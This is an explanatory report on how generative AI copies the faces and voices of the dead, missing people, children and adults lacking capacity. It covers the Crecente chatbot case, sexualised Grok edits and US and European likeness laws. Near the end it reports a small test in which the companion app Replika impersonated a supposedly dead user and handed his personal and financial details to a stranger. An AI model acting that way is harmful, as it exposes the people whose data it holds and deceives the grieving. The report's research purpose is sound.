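# Protecting the likeness of people who cannot consent or object in generative AI

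## The people concerned and how their faces are used

Generative AI systems, which are trained on large collections of existing material to produce new images, sound or text, can imitate a real person from very little material. A few photographs are often enough to copy a face. A person's likeness is the set of features by which others recognise them, mainly face, body and voice. Most rules that protect a likeness rely on the person giving permission beforehand or complaining afterwards. Some people can do neither, or can do so only in part, including the dead, adults who lack the mental capacity to decide, missing people and children.

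Jennifer Crecente was a high-school senior in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend shot and killed her in 2006. On 2 October 2024 her father, Drew Crecente, received an automatic alert that her name had appeared on a new page on Character.AI, a service where users build chatbots from a name, a picture and a short description for others to talk to. As The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) recounts, someone unknown to her father had given a chatbot Jennifer's full name and yearbook photograph, and a biography that falsely described her as a video game journalist. Her uncle, Brian Crecente, had founded a gaming news site, and her father thought an AI might have written the biography and confused the two.

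The chatbot had already taken part in at least 69 chats, according to Business Insider's *An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006 was created* (2024). Drew Crecente filled in the company's support form. He asked it to delete the chatbot, to keep its records of the uploader, and to stop any later account from using his daughter's name or likeness. An automated reply gave him a case number. His brother meanwhile complained on X to almost 31,000 followers, and an hour and a half later the company answered him there: it had removed the chatbot for breaking its rules on impersonation. So the rule already existed, and the blocklists that the company used to enforce it had missed the breach. (Character.AI itself went bankrupt two years later, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported.)

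Fortune (2025), citing the BBC, reported that Character.AI had also hosted chatbots of two dead British teenagers: Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered at 16 by two other teenagers.

### Consent and objection

Consent is permission given before the use by a person who knows and understands what is proposed. Under Canada's privacy statute for businesses, consent is valid only if one can reasonably expect the person to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of the use. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) applied that test to AI-generated images. Jennifer Crecente could not have met the test for Character.AI, which opened to the public sixteen years after she died.

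To object after a likeness has been used, somebody has to notice the use, recognise the person and find an address to complain to, and whoever reads the complaint has to accept that the complainant has a say. Drew Crecente managed all this because he runs a charity against teen dating violence in his daughter's name, keeps an alert on her name, and has a brother with an audience. He told Business Insider that people without such a platform are "being harmed, but they have no recourse". Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, criticised the company in The Washington Post for forbidding such chatbots but allowing them until somebody who had been hurt pointed them out. Removing the chatbot of Crecente's daughter also did nothing about the chats that had already taken place.

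An opt-in rule forbids using a person's likeness until someone gives permission, while an opt-out rule allows it until someone objects. For a person who cannot speak up, the choice of rule largely determines whether others may use their likeness, because silence counts as refusal under opt-in and as consent under opt-out.

### What each group lacks

The dead cannot consent or object, and much of the law no longer gives them rights over their data. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover them. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) finds the same gap in privacy laws generally, and notes that the EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as content resembling "existing persons", which seems to exclude the dead. Relatives can still object, but their wishes may differ from those of the person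 who died. For example, someone might not mind their family reading their diary after the funeral but object to an AI using it to write new statements in their name (Spitale and Germani, 2025).

An adult with advanced dementia or a severe brain injury keeps every legal right over her face but has difficulty using those rights. Capacity, the legal ability to understand and make a decision for oneself, is specific to each decision, so the same woman may be able to agree to a family photograph but not to a talking avatar made from it. When she lacks capacity, a proxy, such as a guardian, a court or an attorney under a power of attorney, has to act for her. Her rights go unused if she has no proxy, and they protect her little if the proxy is the one uploading the pictures. Under the Canadian test, her own "yes" would be invalid if she did not understand what she was agreeing to. That protects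 her from a bad agreement but gives her no way to discover or contest a use that nobody asked her about.

A missing person may well be alive, with the same rights as anyone else, but nobody can ask her permission or warn her. Her family has probably shared her photograph as widely as it could to find her, which also makes it available to anyone who wants to misuse it. The Washington Post describes TikTok creators who used AI to imitate the faces and voices of missing children and had them narrate their own deaths, which outraged the families.

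Parents mostly exercise children's rights for them, but children's opinions change as they grow. California's consumer privacy law divides the decision by age. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) explains that before a business sells a child's personal information, it needs a parent's permission if the child is under 13 and the child's own permission at 13 to 15. Dividing decisions by age does not settle what should happen when a fifteen-year-old regrets something a parent agreed to ten years earlier.

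The groups overlap. Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey were children when they died, and a missing child shown in one of the TikTok videos may also be dead without anyone knowing for certain.

### How a picture gets into the system

Many of the pictures are used as training data. A crawler copies large parts of the web into an archive. Dataset makers extract each image's address and accompanying text, then filter the list and publish it. Developers download the images and train a model on them, adjusting its internal numbers until it can turn a description into a plausible picture. Hong and colleagues audited one dataset, DataComp CommonPool, which holds 12.8 billion image-text pairs from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022. Its makers ran face-detection software so that the download tool would blur faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that the software missed at least 100 million images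 of real faces, and anyone downloading the set can switch the blurring off. The dataset's makers intended it for academic research, and nobody outside the companies knows whether commercial models have used it. But it overlaps substantially with an earlier collection, LAION-5B, on which developers trained well-known image generators including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

Hong and colleagues distinguish the data subject, whom the picture shows, from the data uploader, who put it online. The subject may not know the picture was uploaded, which weakens any opt-out, since a person has to suspect that her picture is in a dataset before she can ask for its removal. Even people who know may not get their pictures removed. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

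Training does not normally store a picture as a file that users can open, but models do memorise some of their training material. Hong and colleagues cite work in which researchers got image generators to reproduce more than a thousand training examples. For most private individuals, the likelier danger is probably that somebody deliberately gives a model their picture.

A user can put a real person's face into a generated image by uploading a photograph of them as a reference. This works even if the person does not appear in the training data, because the system takes the face from the photograph. In late December 2025 the social network X added a button that let users send pictures on the site, including other people's, to the chatbot Grok for editing. Within days users were making sexualised images of identifiable people, including children. Outside estimates for roughly the next eleven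 days range from 1.8 million to 3 million images, but the Canadian Commissioner did not endorse any of these estimates. X Corp. and Grok's developer, xAI, told the Commissioner that they had no process for obtaining the consent of the people shown and that users bore primary responsibility.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed. It reasoned that the companies need valid consent themselves because they collect the pictures and run the tool as a business, and that consent for sexualised images must be express. It also observed that the people shown may not have posted the original photographs. People whose faces appear in obituaries or on missing-person posters usually did not. The companies rejected its conclusions and said they were taking all reasonable steps. In June 2026 the Commissioner recorded the complaint as well-founded and still unresolved, because the companies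 had not shown that their new safeguards worked.

The third method takes more effort. Somebody gathers pictures of one person and uses them to train a small add-on to an existing image model, leaving the large model unchanged. Anyone who obtains the add-on can then make any number of new images of that person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that as few as 20 pictures can be enough. A search of the model-sharing site Civitai for the study found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. In a smaller set of about 2,000 models from Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, which the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Some of the people tagged as celebrities are not widely known. One had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram, so obscurity is not much protection. The count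 also excludes models that people trade privately.

Some of this work was paid. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 requests on Civitai that offered a reward for AI content, and confirmed that 323 were for images of real people or tools to make them. Civitai has since banned models of real people, partly under pressure from payment companies (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). 404 Media later found about 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, where people had reuploaded them.

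Closing one of these routes leaves the others open. Even if every developer removed a dead woman's photographs from its training data, a user could still upload her portrait. A provider that refuses such uploads cannot control an add-on that someone trained at home.

### What comes out

The everyday term "deepfake" has no settled meaning. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) collects research definitions, some of which cover any AI-made alteration of a face, while others require an intent to deceive and one is limited to intimate scenes made without consent. "Digital replica" is narrower and more useful. It means a realistic computer-generated image, video or voice that people can recognise as a particular real person, showing something that person did not do. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) lists examples involving public figures, such as fabricated photographs of Donald Trump under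 arrest and invented group portraits with Jeffrey Epstein. A living politician can at least deny that such scenes took place. In Canada, a replica counts as the depicted person's own personal information, even though what it shows is false, because it appears to be about that person.

A deadbot is a chatbot or avatar that imitates a particular dead person. Spitale and Germani describe systems that draw on material the person left behind, such as messages, social media posts, photographs and voice recordings, and answer in the first person as if they were the deceased. Commercial services now sell them to mourners. In a small test of general chatbots by van Kempen and colleagues, ChatGPT declined to impersonate a dead person, while Replika, a companion app, agreed. The Crecente chatbot was a crude example that had Jennifer's name and face but nothing of her character.

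In that respect it came close to a synthetic identity, an invented persona built on a real person's face, voice or details. The face usually appears under another name, for instance on a fake social media profile or in a fraudulent application. *Reverse Personalization* (2025) notes that generated faces are now nearly indistinguishable from real ones and make such identities convincing. A real person's face can also be reproduced unintentionally. Developers produce collections of supposedly invented faces, partly to avoid using real people's pictures, and *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) cites several studies in which the generated faces revealed identities from the original data. Resemblance alone does not prove copying, since many strangers look alike.

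The use of a person's face is much harder to object to when the name has been changed. Drew Crecente found the chatbot that used his daughter's yearbook photograph because he had an alert for her name. If the uploader had kept the photograph but changed the name, he would not have received the alert, and the page might still be online.

Nobody has a full count of the people affected. The best recent figure, from UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), is that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. UNICEF projected this from household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, so the figure leaves out younger children and those who did not know it had happened to them. Such surveys also cannot reach people who are dead or missing.

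### Four views of what should protect them

There are four main views on who or what should protect a likeness when the person cannot. The first treats it as property that heirs inherit, extending the right of publicity, which the law firm Wiley Rein describes in *Is This Real?* (2026) as protection against unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, likeness or voice. The second holds that a likeness belongs to the person as a matter of dignity and personal data, so relatives may at most guard it and nobody can buy it. The third would ban only specific harms, such as sexual images and fraud, and allow other imitation. The Crecente chatbot is a hard case for this view because it was not sexual, and Vincent Conitzer of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI told Business Insider that it seemed open about being an AI. The fourth would have AI providers refuse to imitate any real person who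 has not opted in, so that protection would not depend on relatives watching for misuse, as Crecente's father did by keeping an alert on her name.

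## The view that heirs should own a dead person's likeness

People who treat a likeness as property hold that it should pass on death, as a house or a copyright does, to someone who can license it, refuse to license it, and sue anyone who uses it without permission. Lawyers call this a post-mortem right. In 1979 California's Supreme Court ruled against the widow and son of Bela Lugosi, who had sued Universal Pictures over merchandise showing him as Dracula, a role he had played for the studio. The court held that the right to profit from his likeness was personal to him and ended when he died in 1956. *Deciding Who Cashes In on the Deceased Celebrity Business* (2013) recounts that the legislature responded in 1984 with the statute that is now section 3344.1 of the Civil Code, and has since amended it to settle who controls a dead celebrity's rights.

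### The case for ownership

The argument for heirs' ownership starts from the fact that a famous person's likeness can still make money after their death. If nobody owns it, the proceeds go to whoever uses it first. Before New York's first statute on the matter took effect in 2021, anyone could use a dead New Yorker's persona commercially without restriction, as the law firm Herrick points out in *New York Enacts New Post Mortem Publicity Rights Law*. Digital replicas have increased what others can take. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave legislators the example of James Dean, whom a film project cast as a replica in 2019, 64 years after his death. That replica required a production company, but by 2025 the sponsors of a New York bill could write that "anyone with a smartphone can produce and disseminate digital replicas", in a justification that the law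 firm Golenbock quotes.

Ownership would also give someone the right to sue. In American law, publishing something about a dead person generally does not give rise to a claim for defamation or invasion of privacy, and the relatives, however distressed, have usually suffered no legal wrong of their own. If heirs own the likeness, a stranger who uses it without permission has taken something that belongs to them, and they can sue without proving that the imitation was insulting or fooled anybody.

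Property law also already settles practical questions that any other scheme would have to answer from scratch, such as who inherits when there is no will, who signs for the estate and how four children divide one asset. A studio that wants to put a dead singer in a film can therefore find out whose signature it needs. The rule is also opt-in, so the studio may not use the singer's likeness unless the heirs agree.

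Performers' unions support this view on behalf of people who earn their living with their face and voice. SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors, recording artists and broadcasters, asked New York's governor to sign the 2025 bill, arguing that the state's law had to catch up with new technology. In its letter, SAG-AFTRA (2025) stressed that the bill would forbid replicas of the dead in films and similar works without prior consent. The union's living members have an interest in this too, because a dead star's likeness that anyone may use for free competes with actors who expect wages. *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026) reports on the union's open letter supporting a similar federal bill, the NO FAKES Act.

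The federal bill's sponsors extend the argument beyond performers. In *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a statement from her office, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, said that AI should not give scammers "a free pass to exploit someone's voice and visual likeness without permission". This differs from the argument about money. Most people's faces have no market price, so a rule designed to keep valuable property in the family may do little for their relatives. How much it helps depends on how each statute defines the dead people it covers.

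### What the state statutes give

Courts generally apply the law of the state where the person was domiciled (had a permanent home) at death. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that Marilyn Monroe was domiciled in New York when she died. New York at that time did not recognize a person's rights in their likeness after death, so the company that claimed to hold Monroe's rights could not enforce them.

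California protects a "deceased personality", which means anyone whose name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value at death or gained it because of the death, even if the person never made money from it. The provision for value gained because of the death dates from 2010. Fennimore, in *Reconciling California's Pre, Post, and Per Mortem Rights of Publicity*, traces it to T-shirts protesting against the Iraq war, which carried the names of soldiers killed there. The earlier wording required commercial value at the time of death, so the soldiers' families had no claim.

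In California, heirs' right to control a dead person's likeness lasts for 70 years. Its older provisions cover merchandise and advertising, and an heir who wins a lawsuit receives the greater of $750 or actual damages, plus the profits from the use. These provisions did not cover plays, books and films, so a studio could put a dead actor into a new film without asking anyone. The California Legislature's *AB 1836* (2024) changed this for digital replicas. Anyone who produces, distributes or makes available a replica of a deceased personality in an expressive audiovisual work or a sound recording, without consent, now owes the greater of $10,000 or actual damages. The law exempts news, criticism, satire, fleeting uses, and documentary or biographical portrayals that are not presented as authentic recordings. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *California Considers a Digital Replica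 Law for the Dead*, the bill as first introduced covered only replicas connected with the work the person had done in life. The final text has no such limit.

The new provision has other limits. For this purpose, an audiovisual work is a series of related images, so the provision does not cover a single generated photograph or a chatbot that only writes. The legislature also kept an older sentence, near the end of the section, that limits liability to products and advertising. A defendant could argue that this sentence defeats the new claim over films, though a court would probably give effect to the later and more specific provision.

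A Californian can leave the right to their likeness to anyone by will or trust. If the will does not mention it, it goes to whoever inherits the rest of the estate. Without a will, the surviving spouse inherits all of it, or half if there are children or grandchildren, who take the other half. Parents inherit only if there is no spouse, child or grandchild. Siblings are not included, so the right of an unmarried, childless actor whose parents have died ends with him unless he left it to somebody. When several people share the right, those who together hold more than half of it decide for all of them. Heirs must register their claim with the Secretary of State, and they cannot recover damages for anything that happened before they registered.

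Section 50-f of New York's Civil Rights Law distinguishes two kinds of dead people. It protects deceased personalities, defined by commercial value much as in California, against use on merchandise and in advertising. Deceased performers are those who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for gain or livelihood. The statute separately protects them against digital replicas, with no test of commercial value. Both must have been domiciled in the state, and the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York* gives the term as 40 years. The law professor Tyler Ochoa points out in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* that an uncodified part of the act limits the right to people who died on or after 29 May 2021.

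Until last year the replica right was also easy to avoid. It covered only live musical performances and fictional characters in scripted works, and only where the public was likely to think that the heirs had agreed. Producers could avoid liability by stating in the credits that the heirs had not agreed. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed the test and the disclaimer, and extended the right to any audiovisual work or sound recording. Users are liable only if they knew that the material was an unauthorised replica. Heirs recover at least $2,000, plus profits, and the exceptions resemble California's. The governor signed the act, S.8391/A.8882, on 11 December 2025, and it took effect immediately, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Mondaq's *New Yorkers Receive Postmortem Rights and Protection Against Digitization* explains that heirs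 must register before they can sue over merchandise or advertising, but that the state neither requires nor offers registration for performers' replicas.

Tennessee law gives every individual a property right in her name, photograph and likeness, with no threshold of fame or value. The ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added the voice and prohibited making an imitation available to the public knowing that it was unauthorized. Heirs hold the right for ten years after the death, and then until somebody proves that it has gone two years without commercial use. An estate that keeps using the right commercially can therefore hold it indefinitely, as Herrick observes.

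Indiana has the longest fixed term of these states, 100 years, and its law applies to any use within Indiana, wherever the person lived. But the law protects only likenesses with commercial value and exempts films, broadcasts and books, so it is a merchandising law that would do little about a replica in a film.

### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S.4591) would add a federal right to these. Every individual, "living or dead", would have the right to authorise digital replicas of her voice or visual likeness, whether or not she ever made money from either. While alive, she could license the right but not sell it. After her death, it would pass by will or under the ordinary rules of inheritance, and her heirs could license or sell it.

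For ten years after the death, the right belongs exclusively to the heirs, or to whoever has acquired it from them, and they need not register anything. To keep it for another five years, they must file a notice with the Register of Copyrights, under penalty of perjury, showing "active and authorized public use" of the voice or likeness in interstate or foreign commerce during the last two years of the term. The Register enters the notice in a public directory. They can renew every five years, but the right ends if they miss a renewal, and in any case 70 years after the death. The Judiciary Committee made renewal easier for some families by adding that a sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person is readily identifiable counts as active and authorised use if it is still commercially available.

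The bill would also cover people who died before it became law. If they had been dead for ten years or more, their heirs would have one chance to claim the right, by registering within 90 days of the act taking effect and proving authorised public use during the two years before enactment. This rule would apply to Jennifer Crecente, who died in 2006. Her father runs a charity in her name, and he could perhaps show the necessary use if the charity publishes her picture, but a family that had kept its daughter's pictures private could not. Even with the right, Crecente's father would have had no claim under the bill over the chatbot on Character.AI, because it displayed her real yearbook photograph, and a digital replica has to be computer-generated.

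Only making an unauthorised replica available to the public is prohibited, so a widow can lawfully keep an avatar for herself. A private individual who breaks the rule would owe $5,000 per work or the actual damages plus profits, whichever is greater. For a company that is not an online platform, the minimum is $25,000, and a platform that has made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Labelling a replica as AI-generated is no defence. The exceptions again cover news, satire and biographical works, but none applies to sexually explicit replicas. Separate provisions cover tools built to imitate a particular person, removal notices and licences for minors.

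The federal bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on 2 January 2025. California's AB 1836 took effect on 1 January 2025, so the bill would spare it. New York's amendments came eleven months after the cutoff, so the bill would probably displace them, and courts would have to decide whether New York's weaker 2020 rule applies again. State laws on ordinary merchandise that involves no replica would continue to apply.

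The 20 May 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act is the fourth in about three years, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025 (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). It went further than the earlier versions when the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it on 18 June by a unanimous voice vote (Kirsten Donaldson, Holland & Knight, 2026), although three Republicans raised free-speech doubts at the meeting (Complete Music Update, 2026).

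On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had voted for it in committee, objected on free-speech grounds. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, also describes a long feud between the two over AI regulation. Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat who leads the bill with Blackburn, called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz's objection left it on the Senate's calendar, and if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

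### An actor and a schoolteacher

Suppose a film actor and a schoolteacher both die on 1 June 2026, each leaving one daughter and no will. The actor's films are still on sale. The teacher never performed for money, but former pupils have posted photographs and clips of her lessons. A company later generates a video in which both recommend its sleeping pills. How long each daughter can object depends on which law applies.

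| Law | The actor's daughter has a claim until | The teacher's daughter has a claim until |
|---|---|---|
| California | June 2096 | never, unless the death gave the likeness commercial value |
| New York | June 2066 | never, with the same exception |
| Tennessee | the family stops using the likeness commercially (June 2038 at the earliest) | somebody proves two years of non-use (June 2038 at the earliest) |
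| Indiana | June 2126 | never, unless the likeness has commercial value |
| NO FAKES Act, if enacted | June 2036, then renewable to June 2096 | June 2036, unless the family puts the likeness to public use in commerce |

In California, New York and Indiana, the company could use the teacher's face the day after her funeral. California and New York require that a face had value at the person's death or because of it. Her daughter might point to the advertisement as proof that the face was worth something, but an advertisement made in 2031 is poor evidence of either. The exceptions are odd. If a gunman had killed the teacher at her school and strangers had sold shirts with her picture, she would probably count as a deceased personality, as the soldiers do. If she had sung for pay at weddings every weekend, New York might count her as a performer and protect her from replicas for 40 years.

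The federal bill is a considerable improvement for the teacher's family. It gives them ten years in which they can refuse uses of her likeness, and a minimum sum that does not depend on its commercial value. People who knew her are also most likely to come across the video during those years. She would still be a little less protected than the actor, because the bill excuses a purely coincidental resemblance, but only if the person had no public recognition or her likeness has no commercial value. A company that had copied the teacher could try that defence, but it would fail in the case of a famous actor.

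The larger difference is in who can renew the right. When the two-year renewal window opens in June 2034, the actor's films are on a streaming service. That alone counts as use, even if a studio owns the films and the estate has no say in selling them. His daughter can file a notice, pay a fee and keep the right for five more years, even if she has refused every request for a replica of her father. The teacher's daughter has nothing on sale. If she has kept her mother's pictures at home because she wants nobody to use them, she has no use to report, and the right ends on 1 June 2036. After that, the bill would do nothing to stop the sleeping-pill advertisement.

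The text sets no minimum number of sales, so the daughter might be able to get round this by selling a home video of her mother online for a dollar. The Register of Copyrights, who can interpret the renewal rules, might not accept that. The daughter would also have to sell her mother's image to keep others from selling it, and she would have to know about the rule eight years after the funeral, whereas an estate with income from films has lawyers who watch these dates.

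The sponsors' use requirement ends rights that no living person cares about, and their directory lets a film-maker find out whom to ask. An actor's estate that has done nothing for years has quite possibly lost interest. But nearly every teacher's family does nothing, including those that would be horrified by a replica. If families could renew just by filing a notice, the law would treat the two daughters equally. Novelists and documentary makers would have a longer list of names to check, although the exceptions for biography would spare many of them this work.

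### When heirs agree to what the person would have refused

The most serious objection to ownership is that heirs may ignore the dead person's wishes to make money. James Dean's family gave permission for the 2019 film, but Dean, who died in 1955 at 24, could not have had an opinion about a digital replica of him acting. Other people do have opinions about this, and neither California's statute nor the federal bill requires heirs to follow them, even when they are known.

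The federal bill protects a person better against her own bad deals than against those of her heirs. During her life nobody can take the right from her, even in bankruptcy, and no licence may run for more than ten years. After her death neither limit applies, and a licence need only be in writing, be signed and describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thinks the limits are too weak even for living performers who license themselves to a studio or a record label, Complete Music Update reports, though a living performer can at least decline to sign again when the licence expires.

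Defenders of ownership have a good answer to part of this objection. If a greedy heir doesn't own the likeness, often no one does, and then no one can stop strangers from using it in ways the person would have refused. Even an heir who licenses one tasteless advertisement can block many others. Defenders can also point to copyright, which in the United States generally lasts for 70 years after an author's death and lets heirs publish letters the author would have wanted destroyed. Few people think this is a reason to abolish copyright. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the author did write the letters, while a replica attributes to the dead person words and acts that were never hers.

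Supporters of heirs' ownership can also argue that a person who cares how her likeness is used should make a will. California and New York both let her leave the right to someone she trusts, or place it in a trust whose terms forbid all replicas. This works for an actor with a lawyer, but not for children, who in most American states cannot make a valid will, or for an adult who lost capacity before she had heard of voice cloning. If a person dies without a will, the decision passes to whoever the statute lists. California lists the spouse first, even one she had left but not yet divorced.

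Control can also pass to people outside the family. California's right can be freely transferred, so the person who decides may work for a company that bought the rights to many dead celebrities' likenesses. The federal bill lets ownership after death transfer "by operation of law" and protects the right from creditors only during the person's lifetime, so an estate in debt might have to sell it even if the heir wanted to refuse every replica.

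## The view that likeness belongs to the person and to data-protection law

People who hold this view regard a likeness as part of a person rather than something she owns, so her creditors cannot seize it after her death and no company can buy it from her heirs. They compare a face or a voice to honour and bodily integrity, which the law protects because they are hers, whatever their monetary value. Many legal systems call this protection a personality right. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) describes such rights as non-transferable, mainly defensive and only partly commercial. Under such a right, a woman can allow an advertiser to use a particular photograph but cannot sell control over her face.

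### The case from dignity and autonomy

Under this view, the schoolteacher whose daughter had no claim in California, New York or Indiana would be as well protected as the film actor, because protection does not depend on what a person's face could have earned. The same applies to a man in a care home or a girl on a missing-person poster.

Extending the protection beyond death takes a further argument, because a dead person feels nothing. Legal scholars call this extended protection post-mortem privacy. Edina Harbinja, in *Post-mortem privacy 2.0* (2017), argues from autonomy. The law already carries out people's decisions about their property after they die, through wills, and Harbinja sees no good reason to ignore their decisions about more personal things. J. C. Buitelaar, in *Post-mortem privacy and informational self-determination* (2017), uses the German constitutional concept of informational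 self-determination, a person's power to decide how others use information about her. Buitelaar argues that the data people leave online keep them present after the body has gone, so death is a poor point to end that power. Anita Allen and Jennifer Rothman, in *Postmortem Privacy* (2024), explicitly include image and voice. Van Kempen and colleagues summarise Allen and Rothman's argument as partly practical, because where the law gives nobody control, technology platforms each decide in their own way.

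In reply to the objection that the dead cannot be wronged, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that some of a person's interests, such as her interest in her good name, outlive her. On his view, whoever damages those interests wrongs the person she was while alive. Even if he is mistaken, there is a reason for the rule, because living people care about what others will do with them after they die, which is one reason they write wills.

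Surveys suggest that many people do care. Van Kempen and colleagues cite a survey of 1,020 Australians, most of whom wanted some control over their data after death. In another survey, of 2,749 people in Japan, only about 20% would allow commercial use of their digital remains, even if they received the money while alive. Respondents may not have thought hard about a product they have never seen. But if the Japanese figure is even roughly right, an heir who licenses a replica without knowing the person's wishes will usually be doing something the person would have refused.

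The argument from autonomy does not cover everyone, though. A child who died at six made no decisions about her image, and neither did a man who never had the capacity to make them. For them, the case for protection has to rest on dignity, which does not depend on having made choices.

### What a living person can demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, covers information about any identifiable living person, including recognisable photographs. The Danish culture ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* notes that it may also cover an imitation of someone's voice or appearance if others can identify that person from it.

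Suppose a company copies a woman's wedding photograph from a website to train an image generator. The company needs one of six legal grounds, such as her consent. Developers often rely instead on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against hers. They must also tell her what they are doing unless that would take disproportionate effort, an exception that a company with a billion pictures will claim. If she finds out, she can demand a copy of her data, object to the use and ask for deletion. The company normally has a month to answer. If it relies on legitimate interests, it must show compelling grounds to continue after she objects. She can complain to the national regulator for free, and the regulator can fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

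The GDPR protects data about a person's face more strictly when they count as biometric data. Article 4(14) reserves that term for data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm their unique identification. Recital 51, in the explanatory preamble, adds that photographs do not qualify automatically, so a portrait on a school website is ordinary personal data. If a face-recognition company converts that portrait into a numerical template for picking the person out of a crowd, the template is biometric data. Article 9 forbids using it to identify the person unless an exception applies, such as their explicit consent.

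Image generators fit this scheme badly. A developer who trains a model on millions of faces is not trying to identify anybody and will argue that Article 9 does not apply. The add-ons that users train on about 20 pictures of one woman are harder to classify. They capture what distinguishes her face from other faces, but Article 9 covers biometric processing "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person, and the user wants to depict her rather than identify her. A regulator could argue either way. If Article 9 applied, legitimate interests would no longer be enough to justify the processing.

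One exception to Article 9 covers data that the person has "manifestly made public" herself. It would not apply to a missing woman whose mother put her face on posters, because the woman did not publish the picture. Like a child or an adult who has lost capacity, she keeps all her rights under the regulation, but somebody else will usually have to use them for her.

### What happens to those rights at death

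Under Recital 27, the GDPR does not apply to dead people's personal data, though member states may make their own rules. When a bride dies, the GDPR therefore stops protecting her image in a wedding photograph, even if the photograph stays in a training set. If her husband is also in the picture and still alive, it remains his personal data, and he can object on his own behalf.

France, Italy and Spain have all used the freedom recital 27 leaves them. French law gives priority to the person's own instructions. Since the Digital Republic Act of 2016, anyone can leave directions about keeping, deleting or passing on their data after death and name someone to carry them out. A company cannot override this right in its terms of service. If the person left no directions, their heirs can obtain the information they need to settle the estate, close the person's accounts and object to further processing.

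Italy gives more weight to the survivors. Article 2-terdecies of its Privacy Code lets someone exercise a dead person's GDPR rights if they have an interest of their own, are acting to protect the dead person, or have family reasons that deserve protection. People can forbid this in writing for their own data held by online services. In 2021 a Milan court relied on the article to order Apple to help the parents of a young chef killed in a car crash recover data from his account.

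In Spain, a dead person's relatives and heirs, and anyone the person named, can ask for access to the person's data or for its correction or deletion, unless the person had prohibited it. If the dead person was a child, the child's legal representatives can make the request, and so can the public prosecutor, who may act without waiting for the family.

Legislators in these countries were thinking of email accounts and photo archives. A daughter could still use their rules against a replica of her dead mother by requiring an advertiser to delete the pictures it used to make the video, but she would have to discover the video first. None of the three laws requires the advertiser to get anyone's permission beforehand, so whatever protection the mother had against unauthorised use while alive becomes an opt-out when she dies.

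### What companies do where the law is silent

Elsewhere the companies decide, as Allen and Rothman warned. According to van Kempen and colleagues, Apple gives a contact the user chose in advance access to part of a dead user's account if the contact presents an access key and a death certificate. Microsoft requires a court order or subpoena. X will deactivate the account for a verified relative but will not show its contents to anyone. These procedures apply to the dead person's own account, but a replica can be made from photographs that other people took and posted.

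Van Kempen and colleagues also tested ChatGPT and Replika. They set up three accounts on each and gave every account an invented name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number. A day later they asked six questions, some while posing as a friend of the account's owner, who had supposedly just died. They asked the chatbot to reveal the owner's details, and then to pretend to be the owner to comfort the person asking.

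ChatGPT declined to play the friend and refused to reveal the personal and financial details, though it indicated that it could delete the chat history without any check that the owner had died. Replika agreed to play the friend and disclosed the details. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and the test covered only three accounts per service and one set of questions. They plan a systematic audit of more chatbots against principles that include verifiable deletion and limits on what companies may do with dead people's data. The small test still supports Allen and Rothman's point, because the same request from the same supposed mourner got opposite answers, and neither answer depended on the dead friend's wishes.

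### Whether the AI Act's "existing persons" include the dead

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. Taken alone, "existing persons" suggests people who are alive today, which is how van Kempen and colleagues read it.

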